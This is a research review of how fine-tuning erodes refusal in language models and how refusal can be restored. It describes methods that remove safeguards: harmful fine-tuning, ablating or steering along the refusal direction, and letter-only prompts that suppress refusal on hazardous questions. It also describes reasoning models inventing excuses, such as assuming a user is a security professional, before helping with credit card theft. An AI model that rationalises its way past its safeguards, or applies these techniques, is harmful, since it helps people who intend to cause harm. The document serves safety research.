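Full fine-tuning broke refusal after 25 updates on 100 examples. But Llama also lost nearly 14 points on MMLU, so the training damaged much more than refusal, and after 5,000 examples Llama scored close to chance. Two other cases are better evidence that refusal is unusually fragile. Qwen's attack success rate rose by 56 points after 100 examples, while its MMLU score fell by less than 5. Training Llama on 5,000 examples with LoRA raised its attack success rate by almost 39 points and lowered its MMLU score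 by about 3.

One earlier explanation was that the loss of refusal came from a few harmless training examples whose gradients, the directions in which they push the weights, resemble those of harmful examples. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled harmful ones. Its attack success rate (ASR) still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A second way of choosing examples with low gradient conflict gave 66.7%. Conflicting gradients make the loss of refusal worse, but refusal can collapse even when examples are chosen to keep conflict low.

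### Where refusal is sensitive to small changes

The explanation Guo and colleagues prefer is that refusal depends on a narrow route from the recognition of harm to the output. They looked for this route by measuring how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each harmful prompt i, let gᵢ be the gradient of the log probability of a refusal with respect to one block of weights. They averaged over 100 prompts:

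F = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

This is an estimate of the Fisher information matrix. They call its largest eigenvalue, λ, the sharpness. It is the average squared sensitivity along the most sensitive direction in weight space. Moving the weights a small distance α along that direction makes the refusals less accurate by roughly ½λα². They also measured sharpness for correct answers to SciQ, a set of science questions, on a model trained for that task.

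After 100 harmless examples, sharpness in the last layer's MLP output matrix had risen 11.2-fold for refusal and 1.2-fold for science. A weight change only 30% as large would now disturb refusal as much as before. Sensitivity was also more concentrated for refusal. In the starting model, before any extra safety training, a single direction accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusal, compared with 27% for science.

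These measurements do not show that sharpness makes refusal fragile. They come from a Llama trained on 10,000 extra refusal examples, which had made refusal about a hundred times less sharp in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still raised this model's ASR from 0% to 59.6%, so low sharpness beforehand gave little protection. The loss of refusal could even have caused part of the later rise in sharpness. The gradient for a reply is small when the model gives that reply a probability near 100%, and it grows as the probability falls. If the probability of a refusal token drops from 99% to 97%, the error triples and its square grows ninefold. But this effect alone should raise sharpness throughout the network, and sharpness fell in the middle layers, so the last layers also changed in some way of their own.

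Experiments with training methods also lend the sharpness account only limited support. Guo and colleagues tried ASAM, which steers training towards weights where small changes have little effect. After training on 100 examples, ASAM cut Qwen's ASR from 63.6% to 32.7%, but Llama's only from 75.4% to 63.3%. LoRA reduced ASR much more at that scale, but it also left MMLU scores almost unchanged, so it may have protected refusal simply by changing the model less.

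The scores for the next word are more direct evidence of an override. After fine-tuning, the refusal score in the Llama with extra safety training still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose higher and started rising in earlier layers than before. The new signal therefore seems to build up over many layers, with the final layer only completing it.

Activation patching provides less evidence than it appears to. Putting the original model's last-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the margin between refusal and compliance, but a patch that late nearly copies the original model's output, so it would restore most of the margin regardless of where the damage was.

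Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. Refusal also partly returned without any training when the researchers began each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This prefix reduced the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one with 256. Guo and colleagues infer that the internal representations survive. The prefix result is weak evidence of survival, since a model that has never learned to refuse can also predict how a sentence beginning with an apology continues.

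### What 100 harmful examples leave in place

Lee and colleagues used harmful data instead. They fine-tuned six chat models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters each, on up to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They applied LoRA to the attention matrices. With 100 examples, every model went from refusing at least 91% of harmful requests to refusing at most 6%.

Before this training, they fitted probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones at four depths of each model. They then applied the unchanged probes to the damaged models, which gave 72 results across six models and three training runs. The probes still mostly ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.995. But in 49 of the 72 cases, accuracy at the old threshold was at most 60%. In a second test with twice as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, accuracy was often about one third, the same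 as calling every prompt harmless. The scores had mostly shifted towards the harmless side while staying in nearly the same order.

This is the pattern a shift would produce, but it may tell us little about refusal, because most of the separation comes from pre-training. On the same prompts, three base models had AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models made from them. *HARC* (2026) gives another reason to distinguish recognition from refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for harmfulness and refusal are closely coupled in the middle layers and diverge most in the late ones, where a model could still represent harm without refusing.

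To find out which layers could still produce refusals, Lee and colleagues ran the original and damaged models side by side on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's activations with the original's for every token of the prompt and reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, this restored at most 5% of refusals at layer 12 but 77% to 91% at layer 15, close to the original rate. The other models showed similar jumps between 47% and 81% of the way through the network. Activations from a harmless prompt did not restore refusal, so the effect depended on the content of the request.

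Training also changed the layers above the jump, but they still produced refusals when given the original activations, so their part of the refusal mechanism remained. Refusal was lost because the activations reaching those layers had changed. Replacing the whole vector cannot show whether that change removed a refusal signal or added a compliance signal.

Writing only the refusal direction back into the activations recovered much less. Llama's refusal rate rose to 37% at best, compared with 92% originally. One setting raised a Qwen model's rate to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, whereas the original had refused none.

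Lee and colleagues also looked for the single direction that best summarised the difference between the original and damaged activations. They restored either the part along that direction or everything else:

| Model and layer | Whole vector restored | Only the main direction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 of 32 (longer training on more matrices) | 90% | 35% | 28% |
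| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 of 32 | 93% | 0% | 10% |
| Yi 1.5 9B, layer 40 of 48 | 85% | 17% | 3% |
| OLMo 2 13B, layer 22 of 40 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The percentages are refusal rates on 40 harmful requests. In OLMo, restoring one direction was enough to bring back refusal. In Llama and Yi, neither part had much effect without the other, so a single weakened direction can't explain the loss of refusal in those models. The comparison covers only four training runs, so it is unclear which pattern is more common.

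### Why the two studies point to different layers

Guo and colleagues place the decisive change in the last layer, while Lee and colleagues find that refusal returns from a middle layer. Differences in training may partly explain this. One study changed all the weights using harmless examples and the other changed only attention matrices using harmful ones, which may not do the same damage. Guo and colleagues also patched a model with extra refusal training, which may refuse in a somewhat different way.

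The patches also covered different positions. Guo and colleagues replaced activations only at the position that produces the first word of the reply. Later layers could still bring in altered information from the prompt through attention, which would weaken a patch in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues replaced activations at every position, so nothing altered below the patched layer could reach later layers.

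The two studies also measured different outcomes. Guo and colleagues measured how much of the margin between two word scores a patch restored, whereas Lee and colleagues counted refusals. If the margin is 2 in the original model and −1 in the fine-tuned one, a patch that restores 40% of the difference raises it to −1 + 0.4 × 3 = 0.2. This is a 40% recovery on the first measure. But the margin is positive again, so the model begins to refuse, and the same patch could count as a nearly complete recovery on the second.

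One study reports the layer with the largest effect, and the other reports the shallowest layer with a large effect. Lee and colleagues use a last-layer patch as their upper limit, so they would also find a large effect at that layer. The studies disagree about the middle layers, and no one has repeated either patch on the other study's models to settle this.

Some other evidence suggests that the loss of refusal starts in early layers. In the medical Llama 2 from the previous section, nearly all the attenuation at layer 13 came from earlier layers. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, also found that the bottom layers mattered most when new training disrupted an old task, though their detailed measurements were on a model trained on invented biographies. A change that starts early can still show up most clearly in the final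 word scores. The depth at which refusal returns also does not establish that refusal is fixed there, because Lee and colleagues found that attackers who know how a defence works can train the model to get around it.

### Removing part of the weight change

Subtracting part of fine-tuning's change to the weights can also restore refusal, without copying activations. Lee and colleagues split each matrix's change into singular directions, as in the weight comparisons described earlier, and removed the two largest. This brought refusal back to between 76% and 100% on four models, while removing two random directions never brought it above 26%. On Llama, the repair worked less well after longer harmful training, bringing refusal to 85% after one epoch of training but only 34% after eight.

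The result is less surprising than it looks, because subtracting the whole change would return the original model exactly, and in a similar Llama experiment the two largest directions made up 50% to 60% of the squared size of the change. The random directions were smaller, so removing them undid less of the training. In a related test of another repair, shrinking the whole change to 8% to 17% of its size brought refusal back to 28% to 78% after ordinary harmful training. Undoing training in general therefore explains part of such recoveries, but a more selective projection that reduced the change to the same size brought refusal back to 80% to 96%.

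Experiments on facts suggest why so few directions matter. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small transformer on invented biographies and then on new ones. Recall of some old facts collapsed, partly returned while training continued on the new facts alone, and later declined slowly. For each old fact, they split the change in the word scores into a part that all facts about the same attribute shared and a part specific to that fact:

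scores(now) − scores(before) = shared change + individual change

Subtracting the shared change removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. All the old facts had moved together towards the new answers, which hid them but kept them distinct from one another. The individual changes built up more slowly and did lasting damage.

In OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained language model, removing the largest singular direction from every weight change also restored most of the old facts, while subtracting a random matrix of the same size had no effect. Recall of the old facts recovered even without this removal when the new facts were arbitrary, such as an invented person's employer, but never when they followed a pattern, such as car models made by carmakers. Palit and colleagues explain that with patterned facts, the shared shift keeps helping the model predict the new answers, so training does not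 undo it.

Refusal may work similarly. A shift towards answering would help on every example of ordinary instruction data, so it should persist, and in Guo and colleagues' Llama the ASR was still 71.2% after 5,000 examples. The slide in Lee and colleagues' probe scores also looks like a shared shift. Repair is weaker after longer training, as expected if a hidden signal slowly erodes. But refusal is one behaviour across many prompts, not a collection of separate facts, and nobody has yet split the loss of refusal into shared and individual parts.

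### Refusal that returns while its direction stays out

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, ran the experiment the other way round. They took five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and edited their weights to make them refuse less. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, the edit was

W(edited) = W − a r̂ r̂ᵀ W

With a = 1, as in the three Llama models, the matrix can no longer write along the refusal direction at all. In the other two models, a varied by layer. The researchers then trained every weight of the edited models on ordinary data. They used either supervised fine-tuning on 262,144 instructions with answers or reinforcement learning with a learned judge. The table shows how often the models refused 100 harmful requests:

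| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |

Supervised fine-tuning brought back much of the refusal. To see whether it had done so by reversing the edit, Glass and colleagues compared the edit E with the change U that fine-tuning made afterwards:

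share reversed = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

Here ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of U and E, so the share is 100% if fine-tuning exactly undoes the edit. It never exceeded 0.8%. Fine-tuning changed what the matrices write along the refusal direction more than what they write along a random direction, but they now write along the refusal direction in response to different inputs than before.

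Refusal can therefore return even when the original connection is still almost entirely absent. Glass and colleagues suggest that the models route around the edit, but they did not trace the new route or ablate the direction again to see whether refusal still used it. A small weight change could have a large effect if it responds strongly to harmful requests, so the old direction may have regained some of its role through new inputs.

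The researchers estimate that about 0.1% of the answers in the training data, some 260 examples, were refusals, so the data was not neutral. Reinforcement learning used prompts without supplied answers, and a model that almost never refuses produces few refusals for the judge to reward. This may be why refusal stayed low with reinforcement learning, although the two kinds of training also differed in their data and settings.

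### What easy recovery proves

For facts, a recovery test can be nearly conclusive. Zheng and colleagues taught a model to answer questions about 100,000 invented people and then trained it on new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from almost 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100% when they started from the model at those first 150 steps, and 96% when they started from the model at the end of the new training. Since one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, the model must have kept the facts.

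Refusal is harder to test this cleanly, because the same reply suits almost every harmful request. In the same paper, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on ten examples with instructions to be absolutely obedient lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%, and fine-tuning on ten refusals raised it to about 99%. The ten refusals may have reactivated a mechanism the model still had, or they may have taught it a new one.

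Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, restored refusal in an 8-billion-parameter Llama that had been fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. They trained it for ten epochs on a single refusal, about bypassing security checks, chosen from 256 candidates. This repair cut the attack success rate from 95.5% to 0%. One example cannot teach a model which of many other requests are harmful, so the model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, unless it had started to refuse indiscriminately. A similar repair left Llama 2 7B's general test scores unchanged, so that model was not refusing everything. But ordinary test questions seldom look harmful, so they would not detect a milder rise in over-refusal.

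Recovery also did more than return the models to their old state. Mistral 7B's ASR was 23.6% at first, 98.5% after the harmful training and 16.4% after the repair. Since the model ended up safer than it started, it must have learned something new from the repair, even if it also recovered something it had before.

The missing comparison is how little training a model needs to learn refusal in the first place. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a Llama 3.1 8B trained with 256 safety examples complied with only 2% to 3% of the requests in a standard harmful set. This is only a rough comparison, because the result depends on what else the model had learned. When the safety examples gave only reasons, the model answered 71% of harmless requests that look suspicious, compared with 48% when the examples gave only a statement of refusal. Repairing a model with a few blunt refusals could also make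 it refuse more harmless requests, but Guo and colleagues do not report a test for this.

Ten examples are far fewer than 256, which hints at a head start like the one in the story experiment, but the source of that head start is unclear. A fine-tuned model may have kept its original connection between recognizing harm and refusing, or it may have kept only the abilities to recognize harm and to phrase a refusal, which some base models also have. Easy recovery is good evidence that fine-tuning has not erased these abilities, but much weaker evidence that the original connection between them survives. Researchers could help separate these two explanations by giving the same ten refusals to the base model, to a chat model with its refusal direction edited out and to the fine-tuned model, then testing all three on harmful requests and on harmless requests that look suspicious.

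## Whether gaining an ability and losing refusal are one change

Claim (c) was that gaining an ability makes a model lose refusal, or that the same change to its weights causes both. If either is true, the updates that teach a task should be the ones that damage refusal, models that gain more skill should lose more refusal, and protecting refusal should make models learn the task less well. If the changes are independent, some data should teach a task without weakening refusal, some models should lose refusal without learning much, and protecting refusal should barely affect how well models learn the task. Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

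### Drift towards a harmful model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights of chat models step by step during harmless fine-tuning. To know which way was dangerous, they first trained two other copies of each chat model. One learned from 3,000 unsafe examples, and the other had preference training on safety data. With θ₀ for the original weights, this gives two directions in the space of weights:

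V(danger) = θ(harmful copy) − θ₀

V(safety) = θ(safer copy) − θ₀

At step t of the harmless training, they measured how far the weights had moved along each direction, where V̂ is V divided by its length:

p(t) = (θ(t) − θ₀) · V̂

Moving the original weights along the danger direction by hand made all three of their models less safe, so the direction does affect behaviour.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions from Dolly and used a separate reward model to score its replies to harmful requests. The weights first moved quickly along the danger direction, to a projection of about 6, while the safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0. Safety seems to decline only a little until the drift reaches a certain amount, and then to fail quite suddenly. Llama 2 7B showed the same two phases, and Llama 3.1 8B showed them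 on one of two datasets.

The projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero throughout harmless training. The safety direction starts from a model that was already safe and represents the change that would make it safer still. That may be a different change from the one that taught the model to refuse, so the near-zero projection doesn't show that harmless training leaves the original safety training intact.

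The drift towards danger could also come from the training method rather than the harmful content. The harmful copy and the harmless run both used supervised fine-tuning on requests with answers, so both taught the model to answer whatever it was asked, in a similar format. The safety direction came from preference training, so it would not reflect this shared effect. A third direction, from fine-tuning on another harmless dataset, would show how much of the movement is specific to harm.

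### Scoring single examples for risk

Wang and colleagues also used the two directions to predict which harmless examples do the most damage. For an example z, they calculate how one training step on it would change each weight matrix m, scale that change to length 1, and compute

risk(z) = Σₘ (change · V̂(danger) − change · V̂(safety))

A matrix whose change has a cosine of 0.3 with the danger direction and 0.1 with the safety direction adds 0.2 to the score. Without the scaling, examples with short answers tended to score higher whether or not they did more harm.

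To test the scores, they ranked each dataset by risk, took 1,000 examples from each of five levels, and trained a separate model on each group. These are the attack success rates (ASRs) for Dolly, with a danger direction from the BeaverTails dataset:

| Model | Highest risk | High | Middle | Low | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
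| Llama 2 7B | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The attack success rate fell at every step in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. Scores computed on Qwen3 8B also ranked the data correctly for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

Fine-tuning on a thousand examples from one dataset can severely weaken a model's refusal or barely change it, depending on which examples are chosen. This is evidence against a strict link between gaining an ability and losing refusal, but it doesn't rule one out, because the main experiments measured only safety. If the low-risk examples also taught the models less, the two changes could still be strictly linked.

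I would also discount the neatness of the ranking a little, were it not for the size of the differences.

Wang and colleagues computed the scores from a chosen checkpoint, and sometimes switched to another when the first ranked the data poorly. Some of the risk can also be detected from the text alone. When a reward model rated the safety of each Dolly example, fine-tuning on the group it rated least safe raised Qwen's attack success rate to 59.8%, so a few of these supposedly harmless examples may be somewhat harmful.

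*Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites a similar result from 2024, in which training on 100 harmless examples with gradients like those of harmful ones raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. But in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, even the examples least like harmful ones raised it above 50%, so the damage must depend on how the model is trained as well as on the data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) adds that the damage varies with the structure of the task, in ways that neither random updates nor similarity to harmful data would predict.

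### Shared directions in the weights

The best evidence that gaining an ability and losing refusal are linked comes from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They identified the main directions in which post-training had changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. If those directions were specific to safety, one could remove them from later updates and keep the rest of each update.

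Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the chat models on mathematics problems, on harmful examples, and on a mixture with 20% harmful data. They then kept only the part of each update within the post-training directions. This preserved more of the mathematics gain than keeping the same number of random directions did, but it also preserved more of the harmfulness. Removing the post-training directions from the updates reduced both the gain and the harmfulness. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning.

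However, the trade-off between the two varied across models. With the mixed data, keeping half of the directions preserved about 62% of the mathematics gain in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 33% in the 3-billion one and 14% in the 7-billion one, but it preserved between 41% and 45% of the added harmfulness in all three. These figures are rough because the scores are rounded and the gains are small, but the shares should have been more similar if a single change had produced both effects.

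Sharing a subspace is also weaker than being the same change. Take two updates to a small weight matrix:

U₁ = [1, 0; 0, 1] and U₂ = [1, 0; 0, −1]

The columns of each update span the whole plane, so their subspaces overlap completely. But the updates are perpendicular, because the sum of their entry-by-entry products is 1 − 1 = 0. A filter that deletes the shared subspace would delete both updates, while a more precise filter could remove either and keep the other. The experiment therefore rules out separating safety from skill by deleting a shared subspace, but doesn't rule out more precise methods.

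The evidence on the first prediction is mixed. Ordinary and harmful training push the weights in partly the same directions, but how much refusal is lost varies too much with the training examples for gaining an ability and losing refusal to be a single change.

### Reasoning models before and after training

Training a chat model to reason step by step gives it a major new ability and often changes its refusal behavior in the same run. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared reasoning models with the models they were trained from. On 313 harmful requests, attack success rates were below 5% for the starting models and 60% to 95% for the reasoning models.

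A pair that includes DeepSeek's distilled Llama is not a fair test, because DeepSeek made that model from a base model, which had little refusal training to lose. A better pair is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and s1.1-7B, which is the same chat model after supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 worked solutions to science problems and puzzles.

Yong and Bach extracted a compliance direction from the starting model, using system prompts that told it to comply or refuse. At the last token of harmful requests, activations pointed strongly away from this direction in the starting model and strongly towards it in the fine-tuned model, s1.1. The model had therefore become more compliant before it wrote any reasoning. When asked to classify the requests, the reasoning models still called 95% to 99% of them unsafe, so the change resembles an override of refusal rather than a loss of the ability to recognise harm.

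The written reasoning then moved s1.1 further toward compliance. Asked how to steal credit card details, the model supposed that the user might be a security professional, and went on to help. In 102 such cases, Yong and Bach regenerated the sentence containing the excuse until it no longer made one. The original sentences raised the compliance projection by 3.1 on average, while the replacements lowered it by 0.2.

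They also retrained the model from the start with safety examples mixed in. Fifty examples were enough for it to refuse more than 95% of harmful requests, with no loss on the reasoning benchmarks. It still made excuses in about 37% of its safe answers but no longer acted on them. A model can evidently gain the same ability with or without losing refusal. These scores do not cover harmless requests, so they do not show whether the model also became too cautious.

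The type of reasoning training seems to matter. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), which compares reasoning models with matched chat models, found the largest and most consistent losses after supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with checkable answers improved reasoning without reducing safety. The OLMo checkpoints in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* fit this finding, since they still refused nearly all the harmful prompts after that type of reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning mostly makes better use of skills a model already has, it may disturb refusal less. But it does not guarantee that refusal is preserved, since Yong and Bach also found high attack success rates in models trained only with reinforcement learning.

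### The refusal cliff

A model that reasons has many chances to change its mind before it answers. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, tried to follow its intention to refuse from one token to the next. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's activations at the final token, using refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones:

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

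Here h is the activation, w and b are learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. The probe was more than 95% accurate. It was then applied at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

In models with poor safety, the score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and collapsed over the last few tokens, which are the fixed template tokens that close the reasoning before the answer begins. Yin and colleagues call this collapse a refusal cliff. Safer reasoning models had little or no cliff. Cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and produced more refusals.

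The probe's high scores in the middle of the reasoning are harder to interpret than the drop at the end. In the probe's training data, every refused request was harmful and every answered one was harmless, so the high scores may partly reflect a harmful topic, which a model can discuss at length without intending to refuse. The probe was trained at the end of the reasoning, so a low score there on a harmful request is better evidence that the model is about to comply.

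To find the cause of the drop, Yin and colleagues examined attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. For each head, they set the other heads in its layer to zero and gave the probe the vector that the remaining head added to the residual stream at the cliff. Most heads had little effect on the probe's refusal score, but a few, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered it.

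Turning off about 3% of attention heads, chosen this way, brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 10%. This shows that the heads affect the model's answers, not just the probe's score. The drop in ASR may overstate how much proper refusal came back, because a classifier that looks for harmful content will also mark a garbled reply as safe. Yin and colleagues rescaled the activations to avoid garbling, but warn that removing many heads can still cause it.

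They had more practical success with training data. For each of 40,000 safety examples, they subtracted the final refusal score from the score on the high stretch, then fine-tuned on the 700 with the largest drops. The models here are DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, and MMLU-Pro is a hard multiple-choice test:

| Safety training | ASR, Llama | ASR, Qwen | MMLU-Pro, Llama | MMLU-Pro, Qwen |
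|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 42.7% | 45.4% |
| All 40,000 examples | 2.5% | 1.0% | 40.7% | 42.9% |
| 5,616 chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0% | 1.5% | 40.8% | 43.7% |
| 700 with the largest cliffs | 5.0% | 3.0% | 41.7% | 44.7% |

The 700 examples produced most of the safety gain and lowered test scores by about half as much or less. The comparison didn't include 700 random examples, which might have done nearly as well, since 50 were enough for Yong and Bach.

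For claim (c), the main limitation is that Yin and colleagues compare safe reasoning models with unsafe ones, rather than comparing one model before and after reasoning training. The heads that suppress refusal might have done so before that training. The cliff therefore shows how a reasoning model can fail to refuse, but not whether learning to reason caused the failure.

### Where reasoning models decide

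Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, placed the decision to refuse earlier in some models. They gave four reasoning models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, a model wrote five chains of reasoning and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers from different chains, so the reasoning affects the decision.

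They then had the models continue from the first sentence of a chain, the first two, and so on, using requests where the outcome depended heavily on the chain. In the distilled Llama 8B, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. On a request about identity theft, the opening "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" led to an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1. When the opening said instead that someone was asking how to commit identity theft, the score was 0. The same sentences had similar effects in the distilled Qwen 7B, perhaps because both models learned from the same teacher. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, moved toward complying or refusing more gradually.

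An early decision is compatible with a late cliff because an opening sentence can steer the reasoning, and the attention heads that attend to this reasoning at the end can then pass the result to the answer. The two studies also used different requests, and Yamaguchi and colleagues included only those on which the model was undecided.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the written reasoning from the activations. They steered the distilled Llama 8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused:

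| Steering | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | the model's original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | the model's original | 39% |
| Away from refusal | none | 70% |
| Away from refusal | written anew while steered | 94% |
| None | reused from a steered run | 48% |

The model's original reasoning, which favoured refusal, weakened the effect of steering, while compliant reasoning led the model to comply with nearly half the requests without any steering. The decision therefore depends on both the reasoning text and the activations. Removing the reasoning made this model comply more, whereas cutting it short made the models Yin and colleagues studied refuse more. The choice of requests probably explains the difference. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model refused, so the reasoning they removed favoured refusal.

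Neither study compares a model before and after reasoning training, so neither can show that the training changed where or how the model refuses. But Yamaguchi and colleagues found one sign that refusal and reasoning share mechanisms. Ablating a refusal direction made all four models comply more and typically cut their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. The same operation had hardly affected ability in ordinary chat models.

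Removing refusal also made reasoning worse, which is evidence against complete independence. But this doesn't support a trade-off, because if reasoning and refusal competed, removing refusal should have improved reasoning or left it unchanged. The decline is what one would expect if the two used some of the same activations, or if the extracted direction contained more than refusal.

### Whether more skill means less refusal

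None of these studies plots skill against refusal over many training runs, which would be the obvious test. The individual cases don't suggest a steady relationship. Guo and colleagues' Llama lost most of its refusal after 100 harmless examples, while its general knowledge got worse. A version trained on science questions also lost refusal after the same 100 examples, and its score on those questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%.

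More skill does not always mean less refusal. In the earlier study of greatest common divisors, two models reached almost the same accuracy, but refusal fell much further in one than in the other. Yong and Bach's model, trained with 50 safety examples, learned to reason and kept its refusal. More training on the same data can still both teach a model more and do more damage. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B drifted further and became less safe with 50,000 Alpaca examples than with 3,000.

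### The cost of protecting refusal

Learning a task does not seem to require losing refusal. If it did, replaying safety examples during training should make the task harder to learn, but in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, task scores were about the same with and without replay. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Unforgotten Safety* that, across three tasks and three model families, replay maintained task performance and lowered the attack success rate (ASR).

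*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows why protection can be cheap even when the two goals conflict. At each step, it compares the gradient for the user's data, g, with the gradient for safety. If they point in opposing directions, it removes the conflicting part:

g′ = g − (g · ŝ) ŝ

where ŝ is the safety gradient divided by its length. If the cosine between the two is −0.2, the remaining gradient keeps 98% of its length, so the model can learn almost as fast as before. In the experiment the gradients conflicted persistently, but removing the conflict kept the model safe while it learned the task. A quarter of the data was harmful, which probably accounts for much of the conflict, so purely harmless data may need even less correction.

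Protecting refusal sometimes lowers a model's performance on other tasks. RefusalGuard lowered task accuracy by a few points, and the 40,000 safety examples lowered MMLU-Pro scores by 2 to 2.5 points. *ThinkSafe* (2026) suggests that part of this loss depends on which model wrote the safety answers. Safety training on another model's answers consistently made reasoning worse, while training on the model's own answers left it stable. Imitating another model's style could damage reasoning whatever the topic, so this part of the loss comes from the training method and not from refusing.

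Protecting refusal during fine-tuning only slightly reduces how well a model learns a new task. Some experiments report a drop in task scores of a few points at most, and several others found no detectable drop. Ordinary fine-tuning often adds an ability and weakens refusal in the same run because nothing in its data reinforces refusal. When a small part of the data does, models can usually learn the task and keep refusing harmful requests.

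## What this means for testing and protecting models

A single round of fine-tuning can change both what a model knows and what it refuses, so a developer can't tell from one test score which of the two changed. The same problem affects monitoring, repair and the decision to release a model's weights. Most of the evidence here comes from open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and some comes from Anthropic's Claude models, whose sizes are not public.

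### Lost refusal can look like a new ability

Take a model that is right 60% of the time when it answers questions on a hazardous subject, but refuses half of them. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, then

score = share answered × accuracy when answering = 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%

If fine-tuning removes the refusals but teaches the model nothing, the model answers every question and its score rises from 30% to 1 × 0.6 = 60%. Anyone who saw only the two scores would think the model's knowledge had doubled. The score can also hide a real gain. If accuracy on answered questions rose to 75% while the model began to refuse 60% of the questions, the score would stay at 0.4 × 0.75 = 30%.

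The size of this effect depends on the format of the test. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) studied it with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The researchers made an open version of each question by removing the answer options, and also reworded 830 of the questions. They then put each open question to Llama 3.1 8B ten times and to Qwen3 8B eight times.

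On open-ended questions, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. When the same questions were multiple choice, with an instruction to reply with only a letter, both models almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused when open-ended. They also chose the right letter about as often on those questions as on the ones they never refused. So the models had the knowledge, and the format determined whether refusal kept them from using it.

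To find out which part of the format was responsible, Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in the open version but got right as multiple choice. They measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", the first word of nearly all its refusals and of very few other answers. With the question and options alone, the probability was about 0.5. Adding the instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05, while adding a sentence that just introduced a multiple-choice question left it between 0.34 and 0.52. The letter-only instruction therefore suppresses refusal much more than listing the options does.

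Part of that drop is expected, because an instruction to write only a letter makes every other first word less likely, including those that begin a refusal. The activations are more informative. At layer 11, questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction in the open version and about 0.035 in the multiple-choice version, compared with about 0.03 for harmless prompts. Nearly all of the extra refusal signal was therefore missing from the multiple-choice version several layers before Llama settled on a letter at layers 15 to 18. Other differences between the prompts may explain some of the gap, and in Qwen the gap was small and noisy.

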